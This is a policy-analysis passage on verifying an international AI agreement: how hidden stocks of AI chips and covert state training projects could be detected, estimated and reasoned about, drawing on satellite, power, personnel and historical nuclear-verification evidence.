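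The motive differs too, since smugglers respond to prices and the rules in force. In January 2026 the American government began reviewing exports of some older AI chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. Looser rules make smuggling those chips less profitable, but they also increase the stock inside China that a government could later divert. IAPS's earlier study, *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, distinguished the limited smuggling of its time from what China-linked actors could achieve if they deliberately smuggled on a large scale. Diversion under a treaty would be closer to the second case, for which there is still little evidence.

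A better starting point would be the total number of chips in China, whatever their origin. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates this by adding up the chips that China obtained through every channel, and a companion article works backwards from the compute that Chinese companies need to train and run their models. A large gap between supply and visible use could leave room for hidden projects, but idle chips and errors in either estimate could produce the same gap, and 500,000 H100e would be less than 3% of a Chinese stock of 18 million.

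### Diversion before the deal

Plan A's estimate assumes that China starts hiding chips a year before the deal. That is a large head start, because the world's stock of computing power is doubling every year, so half of it is less than a year old. On the assumptions in the table, China would acquire about 9 million H100e in that year, and hiding 500,000 would mean diverting one in eighteen of them. Reaching the top of the interval would mean diverting nearly a third of the year's chips, which would be hard to explain as poor bookkeeping.

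Starting earlier adds only a limited amount of computing power. A programme that diverts the same fraction of new chips each year gets only half as many chips from the second-last year as from the last. Older chips also use more electricity for the same work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so chips three years behind the newest would use about four times as much electricity per calculation. The advantage of starting early is that fewer people are keeping records or looking for gaps in them.

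This makes it important when governments start registering chips, and they can start before they agree on anything else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world has 200 million H100e when the deal starts, that the stock has doubled every year, and that 2% of the chips made before registration end up hidden but only 0.2% of those made after it. If registration begins with the deal, 4 million H100e are hidden. If it begins a year earlier, 2.2 million are hidden, and if it begins two years earlier, 1.3 million. Each year of delay increases the hidden stock because it doubles the number of chips made before registration.

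Governments have to announce registration before it starts, though, which gives anyone who expects a treaty a reason to divert chips beforehand. A long public negotiation over how to register chips could therefore produce some of the hidden stock that registration is meant to prevent. Sales records from before the announcement would help limit this, since a cheat can't easily change records that a foreign supplier already holds.

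### How the hidden stock changes after the deal

Chips wear out, and a covert project can't simply order new ones. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement believed that most GPUs break after about five years of use and could not recall the supplement addressing this. The true rate matters a great deal for a project that needs a decade. Here is what happens to a hidden stock of 500,000 H100e at three invented failure rates:

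| Chips that fail each year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Work done in 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 387,000 | 299,000 | 8.0 full-stock years |
| 10% | 295,000 | 174,000 | 6.5 full-stock years |
| 20% | 164,000 | 54,000 | 4.5 full-stock years |

A full-stock year is the work that all 500,000 H100e would do in one year. At a failure rate of 20% a year, which is roughly what the commenter had in mind, the stock can never do more than five full-stock years of work, however long the project runs. A project that needs eight would fail even if nobody found it, unless better algorithms reduced the requirement in time. If every chip instead worked perfectly for five years and then failed, the total would be the same, but the project would have finished all of that work by year five.

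Chips also depend on the machines around them. A broken power supply or network part can idle several good chips, and an ordinary data centre buys replacements from its suppliers. If a treaty also tracked spare parts, a covert project would have to take them from its own broken machines, and its effective failure rate would rise. An increase from 10% to 20% annually would reduce the work it could do over ten years by about a third. The organisers could slow the losses by running the chips less hard, but the project would then take longer.

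Secret manufacture would change this calculation more than better maintenance would. Suppose a project starts with 500,000 H100e, loses 10% a year and secretly gains 20,000 new ones a year. After ten years it has 305,000 instead of 174,000, and its stock eventually levels off at 200,000, when the new chips replace those that fail. The total computation the project can do over time then has no upper limit, so a project that would otherwise have run out of chips can eventually finish.

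Building a secret factory for advanced chips looks very hard at present. The best chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print their finest circuit patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines. Another comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes press reports that a team of former ASML engineers in China completed a prototype EUV machine in 2025. It had not yet produced working chips, and the Chinese government had set 2028 as the target for doing so. The commenter estimated that China had been working on such a machine since about 2019, with state support and experienced staff. A country could more plausibly under-report the output of a known factory. Plan A would therefore place auditors in the chip factories, so the 20,000 a year in the example depends on whether anyone can mislead the auditors.

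In Plan A governments also keep adding declared chips, so 500,000 hidden H100e become a smaller and smaller share of the total. Some readers of the plan would prefer to stop making advanced chips and let the world's stock shrink as chips fail. A co-author replied that a covert project with 100,000 GPUs would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A but might gain a real one in a world that had dismantled its chip industry. If governments cut the declared stock from 200 million H100e to 1 million and missed the same 500,000, the covert project's share of the world's computing power would rise from 0.25% to a third. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would gather AI chips into monitored data centres. The paper describes this as feasible for most chips, but gathering them gets harder as the number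 anyone may keep elsewhere gets smaller.

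## How likely monitors are to find a hidden project

Nobody has measured a detection hazard for covert AI projects, because there is no record of such projects that includes the ones monitors missed. Any figure a forecaster uses in place of the invented 0.1 and 0.3 is therefore a judgement. However, researchers have studied what evidence a hidden project would leave, and how much less a small one would leave.

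*How to Catch a GPU* divides enforcement into three problems: preventing forbidden work on monitored chips, making sure new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding undeclared existing chips. Inspectors can cut a monitored site's power if they can't tell what it is doing. Because so few factories make advanced chips, governments can also halt production at any factory whose output they can't track. Both remedies still work when a violation takes little computing power. Undeclared chips get harder to find as the computing power needed for a violation falls, so the paper predicts that this part of an agreement will fail first. It assesses only technical feasibility, and a government that turned inspectors away could make all three problems harder.

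### Heat, power and buildings

Almost all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, and the building sheds that heat through cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. A site with 10,000 H100e draws about 10 MW and needs large cooling machinery, although the building itself may cover only 2,000 square metres. That looks odd, because only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. Smaller sites look more ordinary, according to *How to Catch a GPU*:

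| Size of site | Power draw | Typical cooling | Where else it appears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioners | 43% of American commercial buildings |

The study's limit of about 10,000 H100e for unconcealed sites comes from one test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below that. The largest of those four drew 3.2 MW, so the test doesn't show where between 3.2 and 10 MW the software starts to fail. According to the study, intelligence agencies may do better than this single open analysis. The study can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e if they are actively concealed,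 although it describes 100,000 as difficult to hide.

Electricity records can also help reveal a data centre, because its demand hardly changes between day and night, while most businesses use much less power after closing time. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. Worldwide, between 335 and 1,325 data centres draw more than 10 MW, which is few enough to check one by one. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW, and at that level they are mixed in with millions of ordinary customers. Monitors also need the electricity company's cooperation, which a government running a covert project could block. The government might also generate the power itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this as possible even for 100,000 H100s, which draw about 130 MW.

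Monitors would very probably find Plan A's covert project if all 500,000 of its H100e were at a single site. At current rates of power use, the site would draw 500 to 650 MW, at least fifty times the size at which satellites reliably detect data centres. The chip count is also five times the largest number that might stay hidden under active concealment.

However, that comparison uses the power needs of today's chips, and satellites detect cooling equipment rather than computing power. If performance per watt keeps improving 1.6-fold a year, then in five years 10 MW will run about 100,000 H100e, and the whole covert project could run on about 50 MW. A 50 MW site would still be above the threshold, but many more sites would be that size. Anyone who uses the 10,000 figure for an agreement in 2029 should therefore convert it back into megawatts before using it.

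Monitors can also listen for the vibration and noise of cooling machinery, which may help with underground sites. The sensors have to be close by, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a country.

### Records and network traffic

Chip records identify the owners of chips more often than their locations. Analysts can trace most of the world's AI chips to an owner, but the buildings in Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres house only 15% of the world's AI chips. A permit or sales contract can connect an owner to a building, but smaller sites leave fewer of these documents.

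The records also have to be accurate enough for a discrepancy to be evidence of fraud. If the world has 200 million H100e and the register is off by 1% in either direction, the error is 2 million H100e, four times the size of the covert project in Plan A's scenario. Monitors who saw a discrepancy that size would have no way to tell whether it was fraud.

Random checks can be more sensitive than totals. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that inspectors verify the location and owner of sampled chips from manufacture to destruction. If one registered chip in 400 had gone to a covert project, a random check of 1,000 chips would have a 92% chance of finding at least one missing. If the project were a tenth the size, the chance would be 22%, and inspectors would need to check 10,000 chips to get back to 92%. Because the sample can include only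 registered chips, the checks are much better at catching chips diverted after registration than chips hidden from the start.

Monitors can learn little about a single-site project from its network traffic. During training, chips exchange enormous amounts of data, but nearly all of it stays inside the building. The traffic in and out, such as software updates and data sets, is modest and looks like other internet traffic. If a project is split among several sites, some of the training data has to travel between them, which gives monitors more to look for. Recent training methods have greatly reduced that traffic.

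### People

A hidden project needs people who can design its models, and few people can. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI. That is few enough for intelligence agencies to notice if a group of them stopped publishing or left their jobs for no clear reason. A large project would have to recruit from this group, and some of the people it approached would decline and might talk about it.

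The published credits of large models suggest how many people might know about a project. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 (excluding Microsoft's staff), 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. The credits probably leave out many others, such as the people who built the data centres.

Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about a covert project has a one in a thousand chance per year of exposing it, on purpose or by accident. If these hazards are independent, they add up to about 0.29 per year for 287 people and 0.03 for 30. The real difference could be larger, because a government would presumably choose its 30 people more carefully than a company chooses 287.

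Whistleblower programmes try to make each person more likely to come forward. The American financial regulator's programme pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests copying it and offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Such rewards may work well on company employees, but their effect on vetted staff who believe in their work for a state programme is harder to predict. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of whistleblowing as unclear for this reason.

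Intelligence agencies can look for hidden projects without the host country's permission by recruiting insiders, intercepting messages and breaking into computers. They have decades of experience with secret weapons programmes, but Scher expects AI research to be harder to find, because data centres and chips are its only inputs with a noticeable physical footprint. Early research may leave almost no footprint. A study Scher cites found that researchers had developed around half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, with less than 8 H100e of computing power. No known technique can find every cluster that small. However, many methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a project eventually has to run larger experiments to find out which of its ideas work. In the two-clock model, it may do some of its work before the detection hazard rises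 much above zero.

All of these signals weaken if AI systems take over the research. A covert project that starts after that point needs computing power but few scientists, and scientists are the people most likely to be under surveillance. It would still need technicians, because common repairs, such as reseating a cable connector, have to be done by hand. Faults are also frequent in large training runs. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, which unexpected faults interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours.

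### When a project is spread over many sites

At 10,000 H100e per site, Plan A's covert project would need fifty sites, each at the edge of what satellites reliably detect. Spreading the project out may not make it safer for the organisers. If monitors had an independent 2% chance each year of finding each site, they would have a 64% chance each year of finding at least one. Dispersal reduces the chance of discovery only if the chance per site falls faster than the number of sites rises. It is unclear whether it does, because heat and power signals fall quickly as sites get smaller, but the number of people and deliveries may not.

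Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that sites too small for heat and power monitoring to detect could still train large models together, so monitors would have to rely on network traffic and in-person observation. Even if monitors found one of these sites, they might be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger operation.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) nevertheless argues that monitors would probably catch such an operation. Its analysis starts from MIRI's draft treaty, which requires owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. An evader who kept every site below that limit would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to set up and maintain each one. MIRI thinks it is impossible to guarantee that none of those technicians would talk.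 It also expects governments to locate a very large share of existing chips when the treaty starts, leaving few to hide. If inspectors find one site, MIRI expects them to look for links to the others. MIRI has since added a memory limit to the definition of a cluster, which it estimates would force an evader to use five times as many sites and would nearly double the cost.

The argument assumes that the treaty is in force, that the United States and China both want it enforced, and that the first count of chips goes well. The number of witnesses also depends on whether the evader wants to stay within the legal limit at each site. A company might, so that it could deny everything if inspectors came. A government that has already decided to break the treaty has less reason to, and it could use fewer, larger sites that fewer people know about. A less ambitious training run would also need fewer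 sites.

It is also uncertain how much challenge inspections would help. Scher points to the treaty banning chemical weapons, which lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse. No member has ever used this power. If governments were as reluctant under an AI agreement, perhaps because an inspection that found nothing would embarrass them, the right to inspect would add little to the detection hazard.

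MIRI has a good case that monitors would detect a private evader under a working treaty. Its case is weaker for a state with 500,000 hidden H100 equivalents, where detection would depend mostly on intelligence agencies and on how many people the state had to trust with the secret.

### Combining several kinds of monitoring

No single signal is reliable, so most proposals combine several. Baker and colleagues describe six layers:

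- security features built into AI chips
- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Each complete layer is supposed to show whether declared work happened as described, whether it followed the rules, whether declared sites also did undeclared work, and whether there are undeclared sites. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement, not as one of the six layers, because a determined state could probably get around them. The 10,000 H100e figure, by contrast, is based on the assumption that nobody is trying to do so.

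For hidden sites, the three hardware layers would rely on keeping track of chips or on making chips and servers that block forbidden work. Tracking could start fairly soon. Secure chips and servers need much more research, and owners might have to replace millions of existing chips that lack the right features. Under an agreement signed in the next few years, monitors would therefore have to look for hidden sites mostly through whistleblowers, interviews and spies.

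Scher reaches a similar conclusion from a longer list, expecting whistleblowers and intelligence to work best against covert projects and calling secret data centres the hardest problem. The paper lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance with restrictions on AI research. Of these, 12 cover declared organisations, 5 cover the use of declared chips, and 3 cover the spread of dangerous models and methods. The other 8 are for covert projects: whistleblowers, intelligence on known suspects, intelligence to identify unknown ones, interviews, search warrants and inspections, statements by leaders against cheating, lie detectors, and sting operations.

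Eight mechanisms may sound like eight chances to catch a project, but several of them need the same thing, which is contact with someone who knows about it. Whether they fail together matters a great deal. Suppose three layers each miss 40% of covert projects. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss a given project is

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%.

Now suppose that 20% of projects have a staff so small, loyal and isolated that whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence all fail. For each layer still to miss 40% overall, it must miss 25% of the other projects. The chance that all three miss is then

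0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25³ = 21%.

Each layer still catches the same share of projects as before, but together the layers miss more than three times as many. A fourth layer of the same kind would lower the share missed only to 20%. If the failures were independent, a fourth layer would lower it from 6.4% to 2.6%. Once a regime has two or three layers that depend on insiders, the next one should probably depend on something else, such as random checks of registered chips.

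Hiding from one layer of monitoring can also make a project more visible to another, in which case the chance that every layer misses it can be lower than the product of their individual chances. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that builds a data centre underwater to avoid satellites, and may then have to hire one of the few companies that know how to do this, whose staff could talk. I can't find a good reason to expect this effect to outweigh the layers' shared weaknesses in general, since a state can often choose a hiding place that needs no outside company.

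The chances of evading each layer of monitoring multiply only when all the layers watch the same route to a violation. Organisers will tend to pick the route with the weakest monitoring. If monitors would catch 95% of forbidden work at declared sites but only 50% of hidden sites, sensible organisers would build a hidden site, and the regime's real detection rate would be about 50%. Baker and colleagues make this point about their four questions when they say that the regime is roughly as good as its weakest answer. Better sensors in declared data centres therefore do little to raise the detection hazard of a covert project once hidden sites are the easier option.

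### Why the hazard changes over time

A hidden project is usually easiest to notice during construction. Underwater sites are an extreme example. Teague and colleagues examined a seabed site with 100,000 H100e and found that its heat would probably be undetectable except in shallow, calm water. Underwater microphones might work slightly better, but analysts would struggle to identify the sounds. Construction would be much more visible, because few shipyards can make the pressure vessels and perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables. Repairs would also bring ships back to the site. Teague and colleagues think a cheat would be more likely to choose an underground or disguised site on land, where construction also tends to attract more attention than routine operation.

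For a project like this, most of the risk of detection comes during construction, when it is high for a year or two. The risk then drops, with small rises whenever the organisers expand or repair the site.

The hazard also changes because both sides' technology improves. In their nuclear model, Allison and Herzog score the technology that helps proliferators (P) and the technology that helps detectors (D). P starts at 20 and rises smoothly towards a ceiling of 120, since commercial demand drives much of the progress. D starts at 50 and rises in steps, because governments tend to improve monitoring after a crisis. For example, inspectors gained wider powers after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991.

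The chance of detecting an attempt depends on the gap between the scores:

P(detection) = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + exp(0.4 × (P − D)))

Without the 10% floor, the chance would be exactly 50% when the scores are equal. With it, the chance is 55%. (Allison and Herzog also print a version without the floor, in which a reversed sign makes detection more likely as proliferators pull ahead. Their explanation and results fit the version given here.)

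In their slowest scenario, the technology that helps proliferators initially doubles about every three years, and detectors get upgrades worth 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. The formula then gives:

| Time | Chance of detecting an attempt |
| --- | --- |
| Year 5 | 97% |
| Year 6 | 71% |
| Just before the upgrade in year 7 | 21% |
| Just after it | 46% |
| Year 8 | 14% |
| Year 10 | 10% |

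Detection seems to change very little for five years, although proliferators are catching up the whole time. It then collapses within about two years, and an upgrade that arrives after proliferators' score has passed detectors' gains only a few months. Three larger, earlier upgrades keep detectors ahead for the whole decade in this scenario. In the fastest scenario, where proliferators' technology doubles every seven months, the same upgrades delay the point at which proliferators pull ahead by only about four months.

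The numbers shouldn't be applied to AI. Allison and Herzog assumed most of them and describe the model as a way to structure the problem, not a forecast. The scores have no units, so nobody could check whether detectors are 30 points ahead today. The model's chance per attempt also isn't tied to a length of time, so it can't be converted into a yearly hazard.

Steady technical progress would probably make covert AI projects easier to hide. More efficient chips produce less heat for the same work, better algorithms need fewer chips, and capable AI systems replace staff who might talk. Monitoring would more likely improve in jumps, when governments sign an agreement, set up a chip register or launch new satellites. AI could also help monitors sort through images and records, and it's not obvious which side would gain more.

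A falling hazard can greatly change a forecast. The ten-year project with a one-year response lag succeeds 7% of the time at a constant hazard of 0.3, but 27% of the time if the hazard starts at 0.3 and falls by a fifth each year. If a new monitoring system restores this falling hazard to 0.3 at the start of the fifth year, and it then declines at the same rate as before, the project succeeds 15% of the time.

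## What it means when monitors find nothing

Even good monitors usually find nothing in a given year. At an annual detection hazard of 0.3, they have a 74% chance of missing a project that exists. A country that cheats successfully can therefore look the same as one that keeps an agreement for a long time. An empty search is still some evidence that there is no hidden project, because monitors would have had some chance of finding one.

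### Updating on silence

Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. Let p be the probability, before the search, that a covert project exists, and let S be the chance that such a project would stay hidden throughout the search. If monitors find nothing, the probability that a project exists becomes

p × S / (p × S + 1 − p).

Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster starts with a 20% probability that a covert project exists, and that the hazard of detection is 0.3 per year. A project then has a 41% chance of staying hidden for three years. In 1,000 such situations, 200 would contain a project, and monitors would miss about 81 of them. They would also find nothing in the 800 situations without a project. After three years without a detection, the probability that a project exists is therefore 81 in 881, or about 9%.

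The forecaster has to know the hazard to get that figure. If it is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.4, silence is less reassuring:

| Silent years | A project exists, if the hazard is 0.3 | A project exists, if the hazard is 0.02 or 0.4 | If a project exists, it is the hard-to-find kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| 1 | 16% | 17% | 59% |
| 3 | 9% | 13% | 76% |
| 5 | 5% | 12% | 87% |
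| 10 | 1% | 9% | 98% |

Monitors would find the projects that are easy to detect early, so after a few years without a detection, almost any project still hidden would have a hazard of 0.02. Another year of searching would have only about a 2% chance of finding such a project, so finding nothing would be weak evidence that none exists. Ten more years without a detection would lower the probability of a covert project only from 9% to 8%.

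The 98% is the probability that a covert project is hard to find, if one exists. The overall probability that monitoring barely works rises only from 50% to 55% after ten years of finding nothing, because the most likely explanation is still that nobody is cheating. Monitors therefore can't learn how well they detect projects just from finding nothing. They could learn more by searching for test sites whose locations only their colleagues know.

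A new search method can also reduce the probability of a covert project more than extending the old search would. Suppose that after the ten years without a detection, monitors get a method with a 90% chance of finding even well-hidden projects. If it finds nothing, the probability that a project exists falls from 9% to 1%. Plan A relies partly on such new methods. It expresses strong confidence that no covert project exists by 2040 in its scenario, because lie detectors and AI-based verification have improved by then.

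Real monitors also raise false alarms. *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (2019) gives a version of the rule that allows for these by multiplying 1 − p by the chance of no false alarm. If monitors have a 59% chance of detecting a real project over three years and a 20% chance of raising a false alarm when there is none, three years without an alarm leave the probability of a project at 11% instead of 9%. An alarm would raise that probability from its starting value of 20% to only 43%, so more than half of all alarms would be false.

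All these figures are based on the assumption that any project began when the search did. Suppose instead that projects keep starting independently at a known rate of 0.05 per year, and that monitors discover each one at a known rate of 0.3 per year. After ten years, there is a 15% chance that at least one undiscovered project is under way. When both rates are known, the number of projects found carries no information about the number still hidden, so this chance is the same whether monitors have found two projects or none. Finding nothing is therefore reassuring only if it is evidence that attempts are rare, and it could equally be evidence that monitoring is poor.

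*How to Catch a GPU* points out that if no new chips can escape tracking, monitors need to search for hidden sites only when an agreement begins. Chip tracking would also make finding nothing more informative, because each year without a detection would be further evidence against the same limited set of possible projects.

### Silence and the forecast for the following years

A project that has stayed hidden for eight years has also had eight years to work. Take a ten-year project in the two-clock model, with a one-year response lag, a 20% prior and a hazard of either 0.02 or 0.4:

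| Silent years so far | A project exists | A project succeeds by year 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 8.6% |
| 3 | 13% | 9.3% |
| 8 | 10% | 9.7% |

After eight years in which monitors find nothing, the probability that a covert project exists has halved, but the probability that one exists and succeeds has risen above the initial 8.6%. The initial figure accounted for the chance that monitors would find the project during those eight years. If the project exists, it now has only one year left in which they could find it, so it will almost certainly succeed.

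The change is larger when nobody knows how long a project needs. The invented project from earlier might need 3, 6, 10 or 20 years. With the same prior and hazards as above, the chance of covert success within five years is 2.8% at the start. If five years pass with no discovery and no success, the probability that a project exists falls to 9%, but the chance of covert success within the next five years rises to 6.5%. A forecaster who lowered the probability to 9% and otherwise treated the project as new would get 1.3%, about a fifth of the correct figure.

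Whether a 9% chance of a hidden project is low enough is a political question. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, compares the test-ban talks of early 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the ban needed on-site inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. According to Daley, both numbers were judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from technical experts. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

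### How long secret weapons programmes stayed hidden

Secret weapons programmes are the closest thing to a historical record of covert AI projects. The dates below are approximate, especially the starting dates:

| Programme | Start | Discovery | Source of the discovery | Progress by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iraq's nuclear programme | 1982 | 1991 | Inspections after the Gulf War, with help from a defector | Small amounts of enriched uranium, no bomb |
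| Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme | 1973 | 1989 | A defector | Factories able to make anthrax by the tonne |
| Natanz, an Iranian enrichment plant | 2000 | 2002 | An Iranian opposition group | Plant under construction |
| Fordow, an Iranian enrichment plant | 2006 | 2009 | Western intelligence agencies | Halls for about 3,000 centrifuges, none installed |
| Al-Kibar, a Syrian reactor | 2001 | 2007 | Photographs obtained by Israeli intelligence | Reactor nearly complete, not yet running |

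The delays range from two to sixteen years, with a median of six. Only Biopreparat had already built what it set out to build. The other four were still some way from producing a bomb, although Iraq had been working on enrichment for about nine years.

Some of these discovery dates are imprecise, because monitors can suspect a programme before they confirm it, or know that it exists and still badly underestimate it. Western governments had suspected a Soviet biological programme since at least 1979, when anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American analysts had noticed the building at al-Kibar before 2007 but could not establish what it was for. Allison and Herzog write that international safeguards largely missed Iraq's programme. American planners began the 1991 war with two Iraqi nuclear sites on their target list, and inspectors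 later identified more than twenty.

Human sources revealed more of these secrets than satellites did. The National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) calls them the surest way to locate a hidden store of weapons or nuclear material, since guarding a store takes few people and produces few messages to intercept. It notes that even Iraq and North Korea had high-level defectors. A store of bombs needs fewer staff than an AI project, so it may be harder for monitors to find. But the importance of human sources also suggests that a detection hazard estimated from past programmes partly reflects how often insiders talked.

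Governments can also know about a covert project long before the public does. American, British and French intelligence agencies had followed Iran's Fordow plant for some time before the three countries' leaders announced it in September 2009, a few days after Iran told inspectors about it. Gilinsky argues in *Sometimes Major Violations of Nuclear Security Get Ignored* that detecting violations is not enough to deter them, because other countries must also be willing to act.

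An outside forecaster therefore has less evidence than the monitors. Suppose governments would publicise only half of the projects they found. At a hazard of 0.3, three years without an announcement would lower the 20% prior to 15%, compared with 9% for someone who knew that the monitors had found nothing.

### Programmes missing from the record

The table overstates the hazard of discovery if some programmes were never found, because it lists only those that were. The five programmes stayed hidden for 36 years in total, which gives 0.14 discoveries per year. If two others had each run for 30 years without anyone noticing, the correct figure would be five discoveries in 96 years, or 0.05 per year. A ten-year project with a one-year response lag would then succeed 63% of the time instead of 29%.

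Nobody knows how many undetected programmes to add to the count of known ones. South Africa announced in 1993 that it had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them. Other governments had long suspected a weapons programme, but if South Africa had said nothing, historians might have had to guess how many bombs it built.

A partial remedy is to start with a programme known to have existed and check who detected it. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* does this for Israel's reactor at Dimona and concludes that the CIA missed it and that other countries' agencies did worse. This method counts misses as well as detections, but it leaves out programmes that are still secret.

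Finding one hidden site can be evidence that there are others. The National Interest's *How to Find a Hidden Nuclear Facility* says that the revelations of Natanz and Fordow raised concerns about further hidden plants in Iran. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Revelation of Fordow+10* argued more specifically that Fordow was probably one of many similar sites, because its planned capacity suited neither a commercial plant nor a military one. This inference assumes that the plant had a sensible purpose, which is less certain than the measurements of its capacity. But monitors who found a strangely small AI site would have good reason to ask whether it was one of many.

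The five delays also depend on which date counts as the start of each programme. Iran began working on centrifuges in about 1985, fifteen years before it started to build Natanz. Using the earlier date lowers the estimated hazard from 0.14 to 0.10, even without adding any missing programmes. Fordow was part of the same Iranian effort as Natanz, so the table has fewer than five independent cases.

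Governments may also be more likely to start a covert project when they expect to evade detection, as Allison and Herzog assume for nuclear weapons. If so, the projects that get started will tend to be the ones that are hard to detect. Suppose that 80% of attempted projects have a hazard of 0.02 and the rest a hazard of 0.4, instead of the even split used so far. Three years without a detection would then lower the probability of a project only from 20% to 17%.

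### Iraq in 2003

Twelve years after Iraq surprised them in 1991, American intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake and overestimated its weapons programmes. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out hundreds of inspections before the American-led invasion in March 2003. They found no stockpiles of banned weapons and no sign that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. Many American officials took this mostly as proof that Iraq was good at hiding its weapons work. Investigators concluded after the war that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no significant stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. According to a study published by Ifri, a French foreign policy institute, this intelligence failure is one reason some people doubt that intelligence can monitor small secret programmes at all.

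If inspections could have found a covert programme but find nothing, that is evidence that the programme doesn't exist. Suppose an analyst starts 80% sure that a programme exists and thinks inspections have a 70% chance of finding it if it does. If they find nothing, Bayes' rule implies that the analyst should be 55% sure. A second, independent round with the same chance of detection should lower that to 26% if it also finds nothing.

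An analyst could reasonably stay at 78% after inspections found nothing if they had judged beforehand that Iraq was so good at concealment that inspections had only a 10% chance of success. Someone who lowers their estimate of the inspections' quality each time nothing is found can maintain any suspicion indefinitely. Even when inspections are very poor, the probability has to fall a little if they find nothing. An empty search can be evidence *for* a hidden programme only if a country with one is more likely to pass the search than a country without one.

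The last column of the first table also shows that a surviving project is probably well hidden, but the probability that any project exists falls from 20% to 9% over the same ten years. The officials' mistake was to keep believing that Iraq was skilled at concealment without becoming less confident that it had something to hide.

They also relied too heavily on ambiguous evidence. Iraq had tried to buy specialised aluminium tubes, and National Security Adviser Condoleezza Rice said they were "only really suited" to a nuclear weapons programme. According to the Wilson Center, the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the tubes' specifications were consistent with earlier Iraqi centrifuge designs. Enrichment experts at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were better suited to conventional rockets.

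Each agency could be right that the tubes fitted its theory. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely the purchase was if Iraq had a nuclear programme than if it didn't. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of the purchase was 80% with a programme and 60% without one. An analyst who had put the probability of a programme at 20% should then raise it only to 25%. An unexplained order of cooling equipment would raise the same problem for monitors of AI.

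*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws the lesson from nuclear verification that good monitoring means avoiding worst-case thinking. This seems right for estimating whether a project exists. A government may still decide to prepare for the worst case, but it should justify the preparation by the harm a hidden project could do, without raising its estimate of the probability that one exists.

### How AI projects differ from enrichment plants

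Making uranium or plutonium for a bomb takes large equipment or produces emissions that monitors can look for. Assembling the weapon is harder to detect because it can happen in small laboratories. Allison and Herzog say this is why monitoring has long focused on the nuclear material. Computing power plays a similar role in monitoring AI, because research on better methods leaves little to detect.

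The amount of enriched uranium a bomb needs changes little from one decade to the next, but the computation needed for a dangerous AI system keeps falling as algorithms improve. A search that found nothing therefore becomes less reassuring over time, even if nobody builds anything new. Suppose a search in 2030 has a 95% chance of finding a site with 10,000 H100e if one exists, and it finds none. A 20% probability that such a site exists then drops to about 1%. If better algorithms later make 1,000 H100e enough, and the 2030 search had only a 10% chance of finding a site that small, its result lowers a 20% probability that such a site exists to just 18%.

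Monitors who find nothing could make that result clearer by reporting the size of project they might have missed. The National Academies study does this for nuclear weapons, roughly estimating the largest undeclared stockpile or production effort that might escape detection. For AI, monitors would have to revise their estimate regularly and compare it with the latest estimate of the computing power a dangerous project needs. If a dangerous project now needed less computing power than they could detect, they would have to repeat the search.

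The last column of the historical table would also be harder to fill in for an AI project. When American inspectors had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which used an identical first stage, they could measure neutrons. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) uses this example to argue that AI offers no comparable signal, because a model's weights and code give no outward sign of how it will behave. This doesn't make a site harder to find, since the chips are as physical as missiles. But monitors who found one might struggle to tell how close the project was to success, or whether its staff had already copied the model elsewhere.

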